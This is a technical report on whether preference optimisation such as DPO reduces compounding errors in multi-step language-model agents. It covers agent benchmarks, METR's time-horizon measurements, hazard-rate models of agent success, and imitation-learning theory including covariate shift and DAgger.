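# Compounding errors in multi-step language-model agents and whether preference optimisation reduces them

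## Language-model agents and how they are trained

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until the task ends. These agents shop on websites, call software tools, deal with customers and carry out experiments in simulated laboratories. An agent that gets nearly every action right can still fail a long task, because its mistakes accumulate or make later mistakes more likely. Researchers call this growth in failure with task length compounding error. Some of them credit preference-optimisation methods, mainly Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), with reducing it. These methods train a model on pairs of behaviours, one better than the other.

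### A purchase in a simulated shop

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) shows two agents attempting the same task in WebShop, a mock online store. The task is to buy a hair growth treatment "in the color 3pc" for less than $40. The first agent searches for "hair growth treatment 3pc" and clicks on a three-piece set of ginger cream at $15.99. The product page has a "3pcs" option that the buyer must select, but the agent reasons that the product is a three-piece set anyway, skips the option and clicks "buy now". It receives a reward of 0.5 out of 1. The second agent, which was trained further with DPO, makes the same search and opens the same product, but selects "3pcs" before buying and receives 1.0.

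The store is the environment, meaning whatever responds to the agent's actions. Each search or click is an action, and the page that comes back is an observation. An action and the observation that follows it make up one step, or turn. The full sequence from instruction to purchase is a trajectory; the two here have three and four actions. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation, and for these agents it is the language model. Song and colleagues have the model write a line or two of reasoning before each action and count that reasoning as part of the action.

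A task's horizon is the number of steps it needs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats the horizon as a property of the task, regardless of which system attempts it. The survey distinguishes the horizon from context length, the amount of text a model can read at once. An actual attempt can take more or fewer steps than the horizon. If it takes fewer, the agent may have been efficient, or it may have stopped too soon.

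What the policy reads before it chooses is the agent's state. For most language-model agents the state is the whole history of the attempt: the instruction, every action so far and every observation so far. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, build each new state by adding the latest action and observation to the old one:

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

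The initial state $s_0$ contains the instruction and the prompt. The probability that the policy follows a given trajectory is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each action given the preceding state.

Under this definition, a mistake stays in the state permanently. Suppose the shopper opens the wrong product and clicks back to the results. The web page is the same as before, but the history now contains the wrong click, and the policy's next action depends on that history. Two attempts that have diverged can never reach the same state again, because their histories differ.

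Some agents see only part of their history. In *State2State* (2026), a prompt for the science simulator ScienceWorld contains the task, the number of steps taken and only the most recent observations and actions, so an old mistake eventually drops out of the prompt. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built an early shopping agent that chose its clicks from the instruction and the current page. When they added the previous observation and the last five actions, its score fell from 59.9 to 57.3 out of 100.

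The environment has its own state, such as a shop's order database, and the agent usually sees only part of it. In this report, "state" alone means the agent's history.

### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given text. When the text consists of expert trajectories, SFT is behaviour cloning, an older term for learning by direct imitation. The experts may be people, hand-written programs or stronger models, and they need not be perfect. For WebShop, Song and colleagues had GPT-4 attempt the tasks and kept the trajectories that earned a reward above 0.7. For ScienceWorld, they took correct action sequences from the simulator's search procedures and had GPT-4 add the reasoning. During training, the model predicts the expert's actions, with the instruction and observations serving only as context. Once the trajectories exist, SFT needs no access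 to the environment. The history before each action is always the expert's, so the model never practises continuing from its own actions.

Offline preference training uses a fixed set of preference pairs. Each pair contains two trajectories or two actions from the same starting state, with one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, while keeping the model close to a frozen copy called the reference policy, usually the model after SFT. DPO trains directly on the pairs, without a separate model that predicts rewards.

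The access to the environment that preference optimisation needs depends on where the preference pairs come from. Song and colleagues let the SFT agent attempt every training task once, had the environment score the result, and paired each attempt with the expert's trajectory for the same task whenever the two rewards differed. They needed a working environment to make the data, but not to train the model on it. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, do not need one. They sample actions from the model at each state in an expert trajectory and pair the expert's action with a different sampled one, which they treat as worse and never carry out.

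Calling either method "offline" is slightly inexact. The data stay fixed within each round, but Song and colleagues repeat the cycle with the improved agent on two of their three environments, and Chen and Yuille sample new wrong actions up to five times.

In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts in the environment throughout training. It attempts tasks and receives rewards, the algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more probable, and the updated agent produces the next batch of attempts. Studies often use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Both need an environment that can restart and score many attempts. Expert trajectories are optional in principle, but most agents begin with SFT because reinforcement learning alone can work poorly. When Yao and colleagues trained a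 WebShop agent by reinforcement learning alone, it did worse than a fixed rule that buys the first search result.

Chen and Yuille compared how long one training update takes with different methods, using a model with nine billion parameters on customer-service tasks. An update with their own method took 1.6 times as long as an SFT update. A GRPO update took 13.6 times as long as an SFT update because it requires fresh conversations from beginning to end. These figures don't measure the total time needed to reach a given score.

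### The test environments

Most of the evidence on preference training for agents comes from six environments. Song et al. and Shi et al. use WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, and Chen and Yuille use τ-bench, StableToolBench and Mind2Web. The lengths below for the first three are averages over the expert trajectories that Song et al. trained on.

| Environment | What the agent does | Steps | Usual score |
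|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buys a product that fits a request | 4.9 | Average partial reward |
| ScienceWorld | Carries out school science experiments | 14.4 | Average partial reward |
| ALFWorld | Does household chores through text commands | 10.1 | Success rate |
| τ-bench | Serves a simulated customer | At most 30 agent actions | Success rate |
| StableToolBench | Calls software tools to answer a request | Varies, from single-tool to multi-tool requests | Pass rate or accuracy |
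| Mind2Web | Picks the next action on recorded web pages | 7.3 | Share of single steps correct |

**WebShop** holds 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 written requests. The agent types searches and clicks buttons, and receives a reward only when it buys a product. To calculate the reward, Yao and colleagues count the requested attributes and options that the product matches, add one if the price is within the limit, and divide by the number of requirements. They then multiply by a factor that penalises the wrong type of product. A request with two attributes, one option and a price limit has four requirements, so a product of the right type that misses only the option earns 0.75. Success means a full reward of 1. The average score can rise while the success rate falls. Reinforcement learning after imitation raised the average score of Yao and colleagues' agent from 59.9 to 62.4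 out of 100 but lowered its success rate from 29.1% to 28.7%. Trajectory length also depends on the shopper. Human experts in the same study compared products and revised their searches, visiting 11.3 pages on average, more than twice the length of the expert trajectories in the table.

**ScienceWorld** (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 tasks from the elementary-school curriculum. In one, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It fetches the fork from the kitchen, wires it into a circuit in the workshop, checks whether a bulb lights and puts the fork in the matching box. The score rises towards 1 as the agent reaches subgoals, so an unfinished experiment still gets partial credit. Wang and colleagues end attempts after 100 steps. *Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games* (2023) uses the same limit but scores from 0 to 100. The 14.4 steps in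 the table are for an easier version by Song and colleagues, who dropped two task types because their solutions were too long, let the agent teleport between rooms and opened all containers in advance.

ScienceWorld and ALFWorld each have a "seen" and an "unseen" test set, but the terms mean different things in each. For ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues use the original development set as the seen set and the original test set as the unseen set. An agent may be trained to boil water, for example, and then have to boil lead in the unseen set. However, Wang and colleagues put substances, animals and plants that are absent from training in the development set as well, so the seen tasks are probably less familiar than the label suggests.

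*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns six types of household chore, such as heating an object and putting it in its place, into text games. The agent gives commands like "go to", "open" and "heat". The unseen set has the same types of chore in rooms with new layouts. The reward is 1 for a finished chore and 0 otherwise, so average reward equals success rate. A failed command returns only the message that nothing happens. Shridhar and colleagues observed that an agent that always takes its most probable action tends to repeat the failed command, so they had their agent try alternatives after a failure.

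*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that must follow a policy document while using a company's database to serve a customer played by a language model. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent has given the customer all the required information, so one wrong refund fails the whole attempt. The check can still miss a breach of the policy, such as a correct return that the agent made without asking the customer to confirm. Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at one task all succeed. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Pass^8 measures consistency between attempts rather than how errors build up within one.

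**StableToolBench** grew out of ToolBench, a benchmark built on real online services, many of which later became unavailable. *StableToolBench* (2024) replaces them with a virtual server that returns stored or simulated replies, and uses GPT-4 to judge whether the agent has solved the task. *CodeTool* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 765 solvable tasks. Chen and Yuille report accuracy on the standard tasks and on altered versions, such as ones with renamed tools, so their numbers are not directly comparable with the benchmark's own pass rates.

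*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of recordings of people carrying out over 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites. The tasks average 7.3 actions each, according to *Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation* (2024). *Synapse* (2023) reports that the test data contains 252 tasks on websites that also appear in training, 177 on new websites in familiar domains, and 912 in new domains. Because the pages are recordings, a wrong click does not change what the agent sees next, so the share of correct steps measures single decisions and not how errors accumulate.

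### The claim about compounding errors

Shi and colleagues, who introduced a multi-turn variant of DPO called DMPO, say that DPO alleviates compounding errors. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, they report an average reward on WebShop of 0.631 after SFT and 0.701 after DMPO. On the seen ScienceWorld tasks, the average reward was 0.568 after SFT and 0.724 after DMPO. They infer from these higher scores that fewer errors accumulated, writing that the improvement "suggests that DMPO reduces the compounding errors".

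Average reward alone cannot show whether preference optimisation reduces compounding errors. In the hair-treatment purchase, the better agent doubled its reward with one click that the other agent omitted, and no earlier mistake caused the omission. An agent would also score higher if it recovered better from mistakes, or if it had only learned to select product options.

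## How small step errors add up over a task

Judging whether higher rewards mean fewer accumulated errors requires a baseline. The baseline is how fast the success rate would fall as tasks get longer if every step had the same small chance of ruining the attempt and nothing else went wrong.

### Multiplying step accuracies

Suppose an agent takes each step correctly with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step fails the task. Two steps both go right with probability $p \times p$, and $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. To find the longest task that the agent can finish at success rate $s$, set $p^n = s$ and solve for $n$:

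$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and call $H_s$ the horizon length. It is the task length an agent can manage at a chosen success rate, so it is a property of the agent, unlike a task's horizon.

| Step accuracy | Success over 5 steps | Over 20 steps | Over 100 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
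| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | below 0.01% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

An agent with a step accuracy of 0.95 finishes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. To finish the task 99% of the time, it would need a step accuracy of about 0.9995.

Raising step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 is a gain of less than one percentage point, yet it makes the 50% horizon ten times longer. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues argue that benchmarks made of short tasks therefore understate progress. If the 50% horizon starts at one step and doubles at regular intervals, step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%, so the gains shrink from 21 points to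 4 even though the horizon keeps doubling.

Most of the environments used to test preference training have tasks short enough for the effect to be moderate. If step accuracy rose from 0.95 to 0.97, the chance of a flawless attempt would rise from 78% to 86% over WebShop's 4.9 steps and from 48% to 64% over ScienceWorld's 14.4. A training method could therefore produce larger gains on longer tasks just by making every step slightly more accurate. Fewer mistakes would then accumulate over a task, even if each mistake were still as likely to lead to another.

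### LeCun's argument about autoregressive models

Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same formula to how language models write. An autoregressive model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. *Objective-Driven AI*, notes on LeCun's July 2023 keynote at MIT, gives the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as $(1-e)^n$, where $e$ is the probability that the next token is wrong. At an error rate of one token in a thousand, a thousand-token answer would be correct 37% of the time.

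In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) compared the tree of "correct" answers with the tree of all possible token sequences. One wrong token takes the model out of the correct tree, and LeCun argued that the exponential decline can't be fixed without a major redesign. He still held this view in September 2025, when he again called these models "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

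*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but disputes its assumptions. The formula holds only if errors are independent of one another and the model can never recover from one. In a 2024 interview recounted in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might correct itself.

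An agent that can repair its mistakes is much more likely to finish a task. If an agent errs on 5% of its steps but notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, only 1% of its steps cause the task to fail. Its chance of finishing a 20-step task then rises from 36% to 82%, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. The number of mistakes it can repair depends partly on the environment. In WebShop, for example, an agent can leave a wrong product page but can't undo a purchase.

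If a fixed share of mistakes stays fatal despite this kind of recovery, the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, only more slowly. For the decline not to be exponential, the risk of a fatal mistake per step would have to shrink as tasks get longer, for instance because the agent checks the whole result at the end and repairs the errors it finds. LeCun's argument is therefore sound about the long-run effect of a constant fatal risk, but it doesn't establish how large that risk is, and the claim that models are "doomed" depends heavily on its size. At a fatal risk of one in a million per token, the 50% horizon would be nearly 700,000 tokens.

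If mistakes are not independent, the success rate can be higher or lower than $p^n$. It is higher when an agent's mistakes cluster in a few bad attempts. In the extreme case, an agent with a step accuracy of 0.95 could make all its mistakes in one attempt out of twenty and succeed in the other nineteen. If accuracy instead falls during an attempt, as Sinha and colleagues found in their experiments, the agent succeeds at long tasks less often than its first few steps would suggest. For agents trained by imitation, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps in the theoretical worst case.

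### METR's time horizons

The best-known data on success and task length come from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced the "time horizon", which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experts to do each task, averages the times of those who succeed, and has an agent attempt it six times. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's success rate against human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

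These horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, and agents often need fewer actions than people do, so a two-hour horizon can't be converted into a number of steps. METR also excludes work that anyone could split up. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, although under $p^n$ getting all of them right would count as a very long task.

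GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a series of forum posts, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were about 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks, so few were hard enough to show where its limit was. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

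METR responded in November with a new set of tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them. The tests include tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but models were weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding.

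The trend is better established than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With a larger task suite, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

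### Constant and falling hazards

In survival analysis, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard for each minute a person would need to do the task. This is $p^n$ with minutes in place of steps. Under this model, an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

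A constant hazard also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because $0.8^3$ is close to 0.5, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one of them means failing the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

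Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This is the standard next step up from a constant hazard, and has one more parameter, the shape $k$. With $T_{50}$ for the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

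When the shape parameter $k$ equals 1, the hazard is constant. When $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on; at $k = 0.6$, it drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a $2^{-4}$, or 6%, chance of completing a four-hour task. With $k = 0.6$, the chance is $2^{-4^{0.6}} \approx 2^{-2.3}$, or 20%. On a 15-minute task, however, the chance is lower with $k = 0.6$ than under a constant hazard, at 74% against 84%.

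| Shape $k$ | Success at a quarter of the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 6% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.37 | 66% | 31% | 5% |

Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model. Ord says they cluster around 0.6, but Hamilton gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models, and at the top of that range the curve is hard to distinguish from one with a constant hazard. The estimate for people was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard at all task lengths, but the shape of the curve changed little. If that is right, progress has made agents less likely to fail at any given point, but hasn't made their success rate hold up on long tasks the way people's does.

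The GPT-5 figures fit a falling hazard better than a constant one. From a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 predicts 21, while METR's estimate was 25. This is weak support because METR read the 25 minutes off a fitted logistic curve. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one and found that each fitted better for seven models. The two curves diverge at high reliability, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because its mechanism seems more plausible, but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

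### Why pooling tasks misleads

METR's curve compares success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks, and a falling hazard can come entirely from mixing easy tasks with hard ones. The data therefore can't show directly that an agent becomes steadier as it works, perhaps by correcting itself.

Suppose an agent attempts 20-step tasks, with a step accuracy of 0.99 on half of them and 0.5 on the other half. It finishes 82% of the easy tasks and practically none of the hard ones, so its overall success rate is about 41%. Putting its average step accuracy of 0.745 into the formula gives $0.745^{20}$, or about 0.3%, which is too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

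The pooled hazard also falls steeply in this example. On the first step, 25.5% of attempts fail, but on the tenth, only 1.1% of the surviving attempts do. The rate falls because nearly all the surviving attempts are on easy tasks, not because the agent became more reliable on any task. Estimating step accuracy from the overall success rate is just as misleading. A 41% success rate over 20 steps implies a step accuracy of 0.956, which doesn't match the accuracy on any of the tasks. That estimate would predict 1% success over 100 steps, when the actual rate would be 18%.

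METR's results contain this kind of mixture. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same 50% chance of success, six attempts would almost never all succeed or all fail. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, noting that tasks with different constant hazards would together produce a curve with a declining hazard. Hamilton's result is therefore compatible with a constant hazard on each task.

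Human time is also an uneven measure of task difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Where extra minutes add almost no difficulty, the hazard will also appear to be almost zero, whatever the agent is doing.

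Telling these explanations apart would require running the same agent many times on each task, or lengthening one task while keeping its steps equally hard.

### Where success collapses

HORIZON, a benchmark from April 2026, comes closer to the second approach. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened existing tasks in four domains in controlled ways. For operating-system and database tasks, they added steps that an agent can't skip, such as permission checks or extra filters. For web tasks and simulated robot manipulation, they combined several tasks into one. They ran two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on more than 700 tasks and collected over 3,100 trajectories.

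In every domain, success dropped sharply once tasks were extended beyond some point, but that point varied. Web agents collapsed after very few added subtasks, while operating-system and database agents kept moderate success rates for longer. In robot manipulation, success fell steeply with even small extensions; an agent might reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely when the task needed three actions in a row. In every domain except robot manipulation, the gap between the two models narrowed after the collapse, as both approached low success rates.

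Wang and colleagues describe success that holds steady or declines gently as subtasks are added, then falls abruptly. If the risk per subtask were constant, each added subtask would remove the same fraction of the remaining successes, so the largest drop would come first and the curve would then flatten. The abrupt fall looks like a rising hazard, the opposite of Hamilton's finding. The two results aren't necessarily in conflict, because METR's curve pools unrelated tasks, which pushes the apparent hazard down, while HORIZON's extensions may make each step harder as well as adding steps. For example, an agent with three goals must keep track of all of them and check that work on one hasn't undone another. HORIZON also counts subtasks rather than actions, and a single extension can add several actions. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability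 on long tasks.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort the failed trajectories into seven kinds of failure. In a check on 40 trajectories, its labels agreed well with one human annotator's (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61). Planning errors, forgotten instructions and lost information accounted for a substantial part of the failures. An agent that can't plan a longer task may fail it even if small errors don't add up along the way.

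Only one of the seven categories, "history error accumulation", covers earlier mistakes that carry forward, and they do so in different ways. One web agent kept repeating a click that had failed. In a database task, an agent built an intermediate table without filtering out deleted records, then used that table in every later analysis. Under the formula $p^n$, the missing filter would count as one fatal error, whereas the web agent repeated its error and could have ended the sequence at any point by trying something else.

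## Why imitation leaves agents unprepared for their own mistakes

Under the formula $p^n$, every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it. Well before language-model agents existed, roboticists had worked out a reason to doubt this for agents trained by behaviour cloning. Such an agent learns what to do in the situations an expert encounters, but an expert seldom encounters the situations that follow the agent's own mistakes.

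### Learning only in the expert's states

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, uses a driving video game to illustrate the problem. A person drives around the track while a computer records each screen image and the corresponding steering angle. A simple linear model then learns to predict the angle from the image. It predicts accurately, even on images held out of training, but when it steers, the car soon leaves the road, and a much larger training set doesn't help.

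When the model steers slightly differently from the human driver, the car drifts away from the middle of the road. The next image shows the road from a position the driver hardly ever occupied. The training data contains few such images, so the model is more likely to steer badly again. That takes the car closer to the edge, where the training data has even fewer images.

This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the agent meets when it acts by itself is called covariate shift. In symbols, let $d_{\pi^*}$ be the distribution of states that the expert's policy $\pi^*$ visits, and let $\ell(s,\pi)$ be the penalty for disagreeing with the expert in state $s$. Behaviour cloning picks the policy with the lowest average penalty in the expert's states:

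$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]$$

When the trained policy acts, its states come from a different distribution than the expert's, $d_{\hat{\pi}}$, which depends on the policy's earlier actions. A model that sorts photographs doesn't face this problem, because mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next. Held-out demonstrations also contain only the expert's states, so a good score on them doesn't show that the policy will do well in the states it reaches itself.

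For language-model agents, the training loss can track wrong actions even less closely. Cloning typically trains only on the action tokens, but the web agents in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) learn by default to reproduce the teacher's full response, including its reasoning. A token of filler reasoning then counts as much in the loss as a token of the action, so the loss can be low even if the model often picks the wrong button.

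### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad the consequences can be. Suppose that the cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the expert's states, averaged over a task of $T$ steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. With $J$ for the expected total cost of an attempt, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as:

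$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The proof is short if the expert always takes the same action in a given state. As long as the cloned policy agrees with the expert, it stays in the expert's states. The chance that it first departs from the expert at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, its error rate in the states the expert visits at that step. After the departure, the cost is at most 1 at each remaining step, and so at most $T$ in total. The extra cost is then at most $T(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T)$, which equals $T^2\varepsilon$ because the error rates average $\varepsilon$.

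If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, an agent would take at most $T\varepsilon$ extra bad steps on average. For a 50-step task and an error rate of 1%, that is 0.5 bad steps per attempt, compared with 25 under the quadratic bound.

An agent reaches the bound only if its mistakes come early. If it has a 1% chance of departing at each step of a 50-step task and does everything wrong afterwards, the expected number of bad steps is 10.9. The expected number rises to 25 if the whole risk falls on the first step. For example, suppose the task begins with a choice between two doors. The expert always takes the left door, after which the rest of the task is trivial. Behind the right door, every step adds one point to the cost. A cloned agent that picks the wrong door half the time and makes no other mistakes has an average error rate of 0.5/50, or 1%, in the expert's states. Half its attempts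 have a cost of 50 points, so the average cost is 25. This agrees with the formula that Ross and colleagues quote from an example by Ross and Bagnell, in which the cloned policy's cost is $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$.

### A game in which one slip persists

The two-door example looks contrived, but mistakes can also cascade when no single step is special. A game adapted from Vodrahalli (2017), in the lecture notes *Imitation Learning*, has two buttons, 0 and 1. At each step the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1. On the first step, the correct button is the one in the picture. After that, a 0 means the correct button stays the same as on the previous step, and a 1 means it switches. Nobody tells the player whether a press was right.

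The expert never errs, so in the demonstrations the last press is always the last correct button. A cloned agent can fit the data perfectly by learning to repeat its own last press when it sees a 0 and to switch when it sees a 1. If it slips once, it goes wrong like this:

| Step | Picture | Correct button | Agent's press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 (slip) |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
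| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

From step 3 the agent applies its rule faultlessly and is wrong every time. Only a second slip would put it right, and it has no reason to make one. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in a process of this kind:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

An agent with a slip rate of 1% would make, on average, 2.8 wrong presses over 25 steps, 9.4 over 50 and 28.7 over 100. Doubling the number of steps roughly triples the number of wrong presses. If the same agent were tested only on the expert's histories, it would average 0.5 wrong presses in 50 steps.

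### DAgger and the cost of repairs

The obvious remedy is to train the agent in the states it will actually reach. Ross and colleagues' method for this, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), begins with ordinary cloning. The cloned policy then performs the task, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier examples, without changing the agent's actions during the attempt, and trains a new policy on the whole dataset. It repeats this cycle and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

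In one variant, the expert takes some of the actions in the early rounds, because a poor early policy may reach states that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest version, with the expert in control only in the first round, often works best.

According to Bagnell, cloning caused three to four failures per lap in the driving game, while DAgger soon brought that close to zero with the same number of labelled examples. A small drone trained with DAgger also learned to fly through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. Its remaining crashes came instead from its lack of memory. It would dodge one tree, lose sight of it and hit it sideways while avoiding the next.

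The guarantee for DAgger depends on how costly a mistake is to repair. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy that errs at rate $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches by itself then satisfies:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

To prove this, Ross and colleagues start with an attempt run entirely by the expert and hand the steps over to the learner one at a time. Consecutive versions differ in a single step, which the expert takes in one and the learner in the other. In both, the learner reaches that step by itself and the expert finishes the task afterwards. Their costs differ only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and then by at most $u$. The $T$ expected differences add up to at most $uT\varepsilon$.

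For DAgger itself, $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the best single policy on the states collected across all rounds, and the bound has an additional constant term. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

If the expert can undo any mistake in one step, the extra cost in the 50-step example is again 0.5. If each repair takes five steps, it is 2.5. If mistakes are irreparable, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound goes back up to 25. Practising recovery doesn't help when recovery is impossible. In WebShop, an agent can undo a wrong click but not a wrong purchase.

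The comparison with cloning is also inexact. The states a learner reaches may be harder than those the expert reaches, so DAgger's error rate can be higher than cloning's. As Bagnell puts it, either the learning problem becomes too hard or one of the policies does well.

DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in any state, and for language-model agents a stronger model can be that expert. Preference pairs provide less guidance. Song and colleagues' pairs include the agent's own failed attempts, so the model trains on some states that the expert never visited. But the preferred attempt in each pair shows what the expert did from the start of the task, not how to continue from the middle of the failed attempt.

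### When the length of the task drops out

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given and asks how much damage it can do. Foster, Block and Misra asked in 2024 how much damage remains after training on a given number of demonstrations, and found that it need not depend on the length of the task at all. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, restate the result for an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. Suppose there are $N$ complete demonstrations, $B$ candidate policies to choose from, and a total reward between 0 and $R$ for each attempt. Ignoring constants and minor factors, the cloned policy falls short of the expert by at most:

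$$\frac{R \log B}{N}$$

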